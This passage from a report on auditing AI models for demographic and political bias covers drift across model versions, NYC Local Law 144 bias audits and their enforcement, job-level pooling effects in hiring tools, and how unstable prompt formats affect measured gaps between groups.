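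Facchini ran the audit on September 14, 2025 with four models and exactly a year later with six. In October 2026, six models judged the original pitch again, along with five new pitches. The three waves took 248,400 calls.

The main effect in this audit is that models gave more money to founders from elite universities. Education is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini does not claim that this premium is unfair. The premium is large and appears in every model, so changes over time are easier to tell from noise. The audit is therefore mainly evidence about how long a measured gap lasts.

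### The model that kept its name

By September 2026, Facchini could no longer call three of the four original models. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 from the service that the audit used. Only GPT-4.1 was still available, under a dated name, which normally means the version is fixed. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-4.1 to shut down in January 2027.

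Facchini measures the premium with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. For GPT-4.1, *d* fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in a year and was 0.38 five weeks later. The prompts in the first two waves were byte-for-byte identical, so the prompt format cannot explain the fall.

The fall is statistically significant if each response counts as one observation. But an auditor wants a result that also holds for names outside the test, and for that purpose there are only 36 observations. With so few, the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.084 before any correction), and the study could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.18. A joint test of nine effects, covering education, gender, five origins and two university countries, found a change (p = 0.005). The evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of gaps changed is therefore fairly good, but the evidence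 about the elite premium alone is weaker.

Nearly all of the fall comes from one pair of universities:

| Universities compared | Premium in 2025 | Premium in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and Utah | €29,269 | €17,629 |
| Oxford and Sussex | €16,986 | €16,524 |
| Tsinghua and Harbin | €4,596 | €4,746 |

An auditor who used only British or Chinese universities would have found almost no change. Facchini treats this breakdown as exploratory, but it suggests that the change has more to do with Harvard and Utah than with elite education in general.

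The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it runs GPT-4.1, or served a different model under that name. The 2025 responses also do not record which model produced them, and OpenAI's billing history does not go back that far, so only Facchini's own code shows that the calls went to GPT-4.1.

### What the successors did

When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to the successor. Facchini compared each original with the model that its provider offered in September 2026:

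| Provider | Premium, original | Premium, successor | d, original | d, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The premium was positive for every model in every wave, but whether a successor is better can depend on whether the premium is measured in euros or in standard deviations (d). Mistral's premium shrank in euros while d more than doubled, because the standard deviation of the amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000. Certificates with limits in different units could therefore give opposite results for the same replacement.

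The premium also took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. Among founders who received money, the gap between elite-university graduates and others fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An audit of amounts alone would therefore report an improvement. Half of the founders had attended elite universities, so the published averages imply that the old model funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, compared with 91% and 57% for the new one. The impact ratios are 0.89 for the old model and 0.63 for the new one. If the four-fifths rule applied to universities, the old model would pass and the new one would fail.

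Only the OpenAI pair separates the effect of replacing the model from the effect of time, because Facchini tested both models on the same day. The other three successors were tested a year after their predecessors. In all four pairs, the nine effects taken together differed between the old and new models. Of the 36 individual changes, only the increases in DeepSeek's premiums for elite education and for women remained statistically significant after correction.

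Facchini concludes that the bias is common to a whole class of models and persists, but that the evidence for it applies to only one model and goes out of date. Facchini developed this theory after collecting the first two waves, so they cannot independently test it. The October wave is a better test of persistence, because Facchini had fixed the expected direction of the education effect in advance. The premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and significant in 33. The other three all involved GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's successor model.

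The size of the premium was much less stable than its direction. For each of the other five models, the largest premium across pitches was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. Some of this variation may come from the order of the tests, which was the same for every model. Even so, choosing a different start-up could change the premium more than waiting a year.

The October repeats of the original pitch also showed that the measured premium can change within weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a larger shift than GPT-4.1's over a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but that change was not significant across names, and its premium had also varied a good deal within the September run. One repeat per model is too few to show how much of this is ordinary variation between runs.

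### Gender and origin

The effects of protected characteristics are smaller or less certain. Women received more money than men in every run of the original pitch, with d ranging from 0.07 for Mistral Large 2411 to 0.54 for DeepSeek V4. Newer models mostly favored women in hiring tests too. GPT-4.1's premium for women barely changed across the three waves (0.18, 0.22 and 0.18).

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders with White American names less than it gave any other group. French names had the largest advantage over them (d = 0.30), but this had disappeared a year later. The advantage of Roma names fell from 0.24 to 0.17, and those of the other three groups also shrank. These declines should not count as five separate changes, because every comparison uses the same six White American names. If GPT-4.1 had only given those six founders more in 2026, all five advantages would have shrunk.

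The audit is weakest on origin, the characteristic that a regulator would care about most. Six names per group are too few for firm conclusions. Leaving out one name could move an effect by up to 0.19, and in most runs it reversed the sign of at least one small effect. GPT-4o generated the names, and Facchini did not check whether people associate them with the intended groups.

### Changed delivery and replaced models

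Facchini distinguishes two ways a served model can change. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the same model but changes its delivery, for example by altering a safety filter, the default settings or the computing infrastructure. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model itself. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to service on July 1, 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged parameters, which is version drift. Since October 8, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is product drift even though customers can keep using the old name.

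Auditors, unlike applicants, have reason to care which kind of drift changed a result, because providers usually give dates for replacing a model but not for changing how they run it. OpenAI, for instance, says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output, but it does not list the dates.

Facchini compared the providers' stated notice periods for withdrawing generally available models with the notice they gave:

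| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice given for an audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the public contracts guarantees a stable model or notice of changes to a particular model. The companies state their notice periods in documentation that they can edit.

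These notice periods only have to be long enough for an auditor to test the successor before customers switch, so they need not last a year, though Facchini objects that none of them does. Facchini's second wave took a day. Hiring an independent auditor takes longer, but three months could be enough, and changes made without any notice are a harder problem.

### Changes between audits

More frequent testing shows how such changes appear to an outside observer. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days. The configurations scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 and rated 15 possible reforms.

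Most scores were steady. Responses on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than responses on the same day, probably because the order of the items changed overnight. Over the next 24 days the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral's chatbot. A new order therefore affected the scores about as much as several weeks did. An auditor who changes the format between two audits could easily mistake the effect of the new format for drift.

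Vasilyev also found three abrupt changes:

- Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chat service. Average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the scores became milder for the rest of the month.
- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data. On those days it also wrote longer comments and expected less from the reforms.
- On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral. It scored 8% of the actions as zero at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% at other times. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and its cause is unknown.

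Vasilyev did not compare demographic groups, so these changes are in value orientation, not in a gap between groups. They still show a weakness of single-day audits. An audit during a short episode records behavior that most users never see, and two audits a year apart are not enough to tell an episode from a lasting change.

Researchers also have to separate changes in the model from changes in the world. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily for four months. Some answers could change with the news, but others should have stayed the same, so a shift in the latter suggested that the model had changed. The study found both gradual drift and sudden shifts, some of which did not coincide with any announced update.

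Results from successive releases fit Facchini's pattern, in which the direction of bias persists but its size changes. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) found that newer GPT versions were less left-leaning but still biased. *Changing Tunes* followed models from three providers for 36 weeks and, according to Vasilyev, found a small drift to the right that often coincided with new releases.

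The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for daily or weekly monitoring because researchers usually cannot recover what a model would have answered in the past. Likewise, if a job applicant rejected in March complains in June, it may be impossible to test the model as it was in March.

### Audits triggered by changes

Facchini proposes repeating audits when the model changes instead of on a fixed schedule. Every response would include the identifier of the model version that produced it, and the employer would keep it along with the exact prompt. A retirement notice, a redirected model name or a new version identifier would trigger an audit. Providers would have to announce changes in advance.

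This would catch most replacements, but it depends on what the provider reports. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose although the version identifier in its responses stayed the same, and nothing Opus 5 reported about itself distinguished its neutral days from the others. An employer also needs a test that does not rely on the provider's records.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap test for whether a model has changed. They send the model the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between identical calls, so the test compares averages over many calls. In laboratory experiments, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year.

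Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 access points to models for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per access point per year. If changes were spread evenly and at random, a model would have about a 58% chance of at least one change during a one-year certificate (1 − e^−0.86), but the changes were concentrated at certain companies. OpenAI's 19 access points showed none, whereas the average rate would have produced about six. This is some evidence that OpenAI's fixed versions are more stable than most, but the monitoring ended in December 2025 and missed most of the year between Facchini's first two waves.

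The method works only if the provider reveals token probabilities, as 23% of the access points on one large marketplace did. It cannot show whether a change affects the gap between groups, so it is best suited to deciding when to rerun a paired experiment.

A model can also change while auditors are rerunning an audit. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026), which tests whether resellers deliver the level of reasoning that customers pay for, found that models changed during its experiments. It therefore sends the two requests in each pair at the same time, so that any change affects both. Auditors would benefit from sending paired applications the same way. If they send all the men's applications in the morning and all the women's in the afternoon, a change to the model at noon will look like a gender gap.

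Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models, since evidence about a class would still apply after any one model is replaced. This works for finding the direction of a gap. But the elite premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the 2026 runs of the original pitch, so a class audit is weak evidence of whether a particular model stays within a limit.

### Choosing what to test again

An auditor who can repeat more than one task has to decide which ones matter. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, asked 500 American adults for help with this choice. GPT-5.4, not the participants, wrote the test prompts, using activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time. One scenario was whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse.

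GPT-5.4 then made each choice while playing each of 20 invented characters from each group, with groups defined by race, gender or political ideology. Alexander and colleagues kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Like the earlier experiment by Li, Shirado and Das, this experiment measures how a model portrays members of a group, not how it treats applicants.

The 506 cases do not show how common such differences are, because the researchers searched for them. When a scenario showed no significant difference, GPT-5.4 could rewrite it up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% level, a combination of activity and characteristic with no real difference has up to a 19% chance of passing the significance test. But most of the differences are probably real responses to the characters, because two other models broadly reproduced the order of the groups in more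 than 92% of the 306 cases retested.

Participants saw two of these 306 cases at a time and chose the one that more deserved a review. On repeated pairs they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Their 8,010 choices still placed 36 cases clearly above average in need of review and 34 clearly below. Participants gave priority to cases with high stakes and to cases in which every character from a group made the same choice. The size of the difference mattered only for political ideology.

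Participants also overlooked some stereotypes because they found them believable. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was realistic. Participants gave gender cases the lowest priority overall. An auditor who followed such a ranking could neglect the gaps that people are most used to, so the written objections may be more useful than the votes.

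An auditor who wanted prompts from many people would have to ask them to write the scenarios. Alexander and colleagues suggest using human-written scenarios in future work, because GPT-5.4's associations may have shaped the scenarios it wrote.

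## What audit laws require and what the audits have shown

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires some employers who use AI to screen applicants to publish a bias audit every year. It was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. The law's record is the best evidence so far of what happens when a government makes such audits mandatory. Most other governments have avoided prescribing a test.

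### How a New York bias audit works

The law covers hiring and promotion tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, label, recommendation or ranking. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other factor, or uses to overrule other conclusions. A language model that ranks résumés would probably count if recruiters simply interviewed the top ten. An employer whose recruiters treat the ranking as one factor among several could argue that the law doesn't apply.

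The employer must engage an independent auditor who had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or have a financial interest in either.

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning the tool's results for real applicants. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data for a joint audit. An employer can rely on that audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where it came from. The rule does not define "statistically significant".

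The audit compares men with women, seven categories of race and ethnicity with one another, and the 14 combinations of the two. It does not cover religion, age, disability or class. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from selection rates in the usual way. If it scores them, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates, for each group,

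scoring rate = members who score above the median / all members

The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate, meaning the share of its members who score above the median, divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. This formula can miss a gap in who gets interviewed, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 10 points and averages 2 points apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews the top 10%, it selects 11.7% of one group and 8.3% of the other, and the ratio is 0.70.

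Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer may not use the tool if the latest audit is more than a year old.

Local Law 144 does not require a tool to reach a minimum impact ratio. The rule illustrates the scoring formula with an imaginary tool that rates 168 applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 in that example. An employer who published that result could keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

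A fixed pass mark would also work badly with so few applicants. The 14 combinations of sex and race in the example have 12 members on average. If each had exactly 12, and every applicant had an even chance of scoring above the median, the highest scoring rate would typically be near 75% and the lowest near 25%, so the ratio would be about a third even without bias. The rule does not require confidence intervals, so readers have to judge from the group sizes how much of a gap could be chance.

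The rule does not specify a prompt, a number of formats or a measure of reliability. Historical data partly makes up for this because it comes from prompts that employers used, and it can reveal disparate impact that paired experiments miss. But employers who pool their data may have written different prompts, and the result would then describe a mixture that no applicant faced. The rule also does not specify whether rewriting the prompt creates a new tool that needs a new audit.

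### What employers published

The city keeps no public list of audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year searching for them and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% used applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

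This does not prove that most employers are breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring it or is exempt. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

In 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues analyzed, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. The earlier study found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.80. These two figures are compatible. For example, if an audit reports 20 ratios and each independently has a 4% chance of being below 0.80, there is a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) that at least one is.

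All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, where groups are smaller, and none came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a nonwhite group was selected or scored highly at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern, so some of the low ratios are probably due to chance.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate. If *n* members of the group applied, *s* of them were successful, and *x* further applicants are of unknown race, the true rate lies between

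s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the rule's example of a selection tool, 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants advance, a ratio of selection rates of 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. The lower limit of the ratio is 0.51, which assumes that all 250 are Black and none advanced. The upper limit is 1.27, which assumes that all 250 are Black and all advanced.

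In the published audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 under this extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. Even under that assumption, many of the reassuring ratios are uncertain.

Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. Of the 44 reports, 16% relied on test data. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, and in another every group had the same selection rate. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the rule's definition. Several employers that used tools from the same vendor, HireVue, published partly identical results. They might have pooled their data, but readers could not tell how much of it came from the employer whose website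 they were reading.

Auditors and vendors nevertheless made broad claims. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a tool a failing result.

Annual renewal also worked poorly. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024, and some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. An audit that reuses old data could not detect changes made to a served model after that period.

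### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. Staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

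The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including stronger reviews of bias audits. It declined to look systematically for violations that nobody had reported. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

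Relying on complaints is a weak strategy because applicants rarely know a tool has assessed them unless the employer tells them. Employers also have some reason not to disclose. A published ratio of 0.60 could help a claimant in a discrimination suit, while an employer who publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, and the department that issues the fines has seldom looked for violations.

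That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm includes algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### How pooling across jobs can hide a gap

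The calculation itself has a weakness that better enforcement would not fix. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software recommended applicants to employers based on how the applicants played online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

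For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications scored too low, and employers were unlikely to consider them further. Prompt format did not affect the results, because the models were not language models and applicants to different jobs played largely the same games.

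Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications, as the company's researchers had done in an earlier study, and found no group with an impact ratio below 0.80. They then tested each position separately and counted adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. In the table, the ratios are calculated from the published selection rates, and the last column includes the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

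| Group | Recommended, all jobs pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates and 14.7% of those from Asian candidates. The share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants was 3.1% in sales, 16.7% in computing and mathematics, and 25% in architecture and engineering, where only eight positions could be tested.

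Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains the difference with a tool that favors Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavors them for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
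|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 1.33 |
| Finance | 150 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0.60 |
| Both | 550 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 | 1.00 |

Pooling can hide a gap even if no job favors the disadvantaged group. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30% and 22% for finance jobs. The ratios of the Black rate to the white rate are 0.75 and 0.73. If 900 of 1,000 Black applicants and 500 of 1,000 white applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the rest apply for finance jobs, the pooled rates are 56% for Black applicants and 55% for white applicants. The gap disappears because more Black applicants chose the job that is easier to get.

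In the pymetrics data, dilution may matter more than either of these effects. White applicants faced adverse impact in only 0.5% of positions, so probably few positions had a large opposite gap to cancel the others out. Most positions had smaller gaps or none, and averaging these with the worst positions keeps the overall ratio above 0.80.

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) presents the study as evidence that tools pass their audits while discriminating. This inference is reasonable, but the study examined no Local Law 144 audits, and its data end before the city began enforcing the law. The study is relevant to these audits because the city's example of a bias audit merges data from several employers without separating their jobs, whereas Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position.

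Testing by position can't give a firm result for many jobs because they attract too few applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race, and race was unknown for about 60% of applicants. An auditor could publish the pooled figure alongside the results for each position with enough applicants, and say how many positions had too few to test.

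Some reports also overstate the findings. If the tools had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the rate of the most favored group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced. The study did not measure qualifications, although PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes these applicants as qualified. The study also could not show whether the games predicted performance or whether a less harmful alternative existed, so it covers only the first step of a disparate impact claim. The researchers do not yet know why the tools produced the gaps (Stanford University, 2026).

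Bommasani and colleagues found another effect that no audit of a single employer could detect. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). They attribute the excess to many employers depending on one vendor, and point out that rejections were close to independent in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. But the résumés in that experiment were designed to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant would often be rejected everywhere even if every employer used a different vendor.

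Responsibility for these results is also in dispute. Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead researchers, told Dunham that the hiring company faces the legal risk, not the vendor. But in *Mobley v. Workday*, a man is suing the vendor, saying that companies using Workday's software passed him over for more than 100 positions. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves.

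### California, Colorado and the European Union

Outside New York City, lawmakers have relied more on general duties than on a set calculation. None of the rules below specifies which prompt to use or how many formats to test.

| Rule | Applies from | Duty to test for group gaps | Closest provision to a reliability requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's employment regulations | October 2025 | None, but testing counts as evidence | Courts can consider the quality and recency of testing |
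| Colorado's new AI law | January 2027 | None | Developers must report material updates |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers must check data for bias and test the system | Systems must perform consistently over their lifetime |

California's regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated decision systems. They do not require an audit, but evidence of testing for bias, or the lack of it, is relevant when an applicant sues. The quality, recency and scope of the testing also matter, as do its results and the employer's response. An applicant could argue that an audit in a single prompt format was poor evidence, though a court would decide how much weight to give that argument. PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that state lawmakers were also working on new testing and transparency duties for employers and developers.

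Colorado has moved away from audits. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and employers to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. The state replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before those duties took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that employers will have to tell applicants when an automated tool materially influences a decision. If the outcome is unfavorable, they will have to explain the tool's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person with the authority to change the decision. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still have delayed the new law's start when the governor signed it.

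These rights help individuals more than groups. A reviewer who sees one rejected application can correct a factual error, but cannot see that the tool recommends one group at 0.70 times the rate of another. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still covers such differences between groups. The new law divides liability between developer and employer according to fault. It also requires developers to tell their customers about material updates within a reasonable time, which would give auditors some of the warning that Facchini found missing from providers' contracts.

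The EU's AI Act imposes the most detailed duties. It classifies most AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, and Bommasani and colleagues think the pymetrics system would probably have qualified. Providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance and, where appropriate, report how well it performs for particular groups. For recruitment systems, providers normally assess their own compliance without an outside auditor, and they must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

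Fixing the threshold in advance makes it harder to search for a format that passes. But the provider chooses the metric, the threshold and the prompts, and could satisfy the wording with one convenient format. The Act requires consistent performance but doesn't specify how to measure it. European standards bodies are working on technical standards that may fill in some of this. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

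### Rules and tests for political neutrality

The rules so far concern decisions about people, but a July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, addresses the values that models express. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

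The word "intentionally" makes the order resemble a ban on disparate treatment. A model that leans left because of its training text would not obviously violate the order, even if a questionnaire showed a large lean. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, but it does not settle whether a developer may train a model to reduce a racial gap in its hiring recommendations.

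Under guidance the White House budget office issued in December 2025, agencies must write the neutrality requirements into contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as a description of the model, its acceptable uses and a way for users to report problems. They can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. The guidance sets no standard prompts, minimum number of formats or reliability threshold, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model.

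OpenAI (2025) tested its own models for political bias in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, using about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five prompts, ranging in slant from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the replies for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Because the five prompts differ in political slant, the test does not show whether a neutral change of wording would change the score.

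In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, Anthropic (2025) used a design closer to a paired-application experiment. It sent models 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

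Both tests grade written replies, which are closer to what users receive than answers to a forced-choice questionnaire. In both, though, the developer designed the test and used its own model to grade the replies. To check its model's grading, Anthropic had other models grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the replies, whereas two human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time. This check measures how reliable the grades are when the judge changes, and the choice of judge mattered far more than wording in one of the benchmarks that Messing analyzed. But the check did not vary the prompt format, so a two-point difference between models could depend on how Anthropic phrased the requests.

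Political even-handedness also differs from equal treatment of the groups that discrimination law protects. A model could argue equally well for both sides of a debate about taxes and still recommend lower salaries for women.

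## How to state a result when the measurement is unstable

The audit laws leave it to auditors to decide how to report a group gap that differs between prompt formats. An auditor can separate a format's effect on everyone from its effect on one group, then state which formats the result covers. This is better than reporting a single figure, which omits the differences between formats, or ten separate figures, from which an employer cannot tell whether the model is acceptable.

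### The parts of a score

Suppose a model scores job applications from 0 to 100. The average score of one group in one format has five parts:

score = overall level + format effect + group effect + group-by-format effect + noise

The overall level is the average score over all groups and formats. The format effect is how much a format raises or lowers everyone's score, and the group effect is how far a group scores above or below average across formats. The group-by-format effect is how much a format changes one group's score beyond its effect on everyone. Noise comes from the choice of applications and from variation between identical calls.

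To find the gap between groups A and B, the auditor subtracts one group's score from the other's within the same format. Both scores contain the same overall level and the same format effect, so these cancel:

gap = difference in group effects + difference in group-by-format effects + noise

Suppose the overall average score is 60. A terse wording lowers all scores by 8 points, and a detailed wording raises them by 8. Group A scores 1 point above average and group B 1 point below. Groups A and B then score 53 and 51 with the terse wording, and 69 and 67 with the detailed one. Each group's score changes by 16 points between wordings, but the gap stays at 2 points, so unstable scores don't necessarily mean an unstable gap. The wording's effect cancels only if both groups are tested with the same wording. An auditor who tested group A with the detailed wording and group B with the terse one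 would report a gap of 18 points. The gap itself can also depend on the wording. If the terse wording lowered group B's score by another 3 points, the gap would be 5 points with that wording and still 2 with the detailed one.

Much of the evidence on format instability concerns levels rather than differences between groups. Libovický found that greedy decoding moved Mistral 7B's answers much farther from those of Americans. This was a large effect on the level, but it did not show that the model had moved closer to one group of Americans than to another. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes the same distinction for ratings of language learners. Its "relative" error includes only what changes the order of the learners, while its "absolute" error also includes shifts that affect them all. In its simulated data, the two kinds of prompt effect were about equally large (3.2% and 3.3% of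 the variance), so comparing learners under the same prompt would remove only about half of the variance due to the prompt.

Alignment scores are a difficult case because a prompt format that moves the model's answer closer to one group's can move it away from another's, which is a group-by-format effect.

An auditor can estimate the group-by-format effect directly. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for rating versus ranking, with four group comparisons in each of three domains. None of the 12 estimates differed detectably from zero, but all nine intervals for racial and ethnic groups included an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is large enough to matter for hiring.

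Changing a name or a pronoun to measure a group effect also changes the text, which can itself change the model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They recommend comparing every demographic change with paraphrases that alter about as much of the text. When they applied this comparison to an earlier medical study, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% level.

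Flip rates can miss a small but consistent bias, so Yang and colleagues also tested the direction of the changes. They found a clear gender bias in a task that classified people's occupations from their biographies. The similar flip rates for the medical answers, 14.9% and 14.1%, do not prove that gender had no effect on those answers. If the two rates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for their difference runs from about −2.4 to 4.0 percentage points.

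### Why ratios can still move

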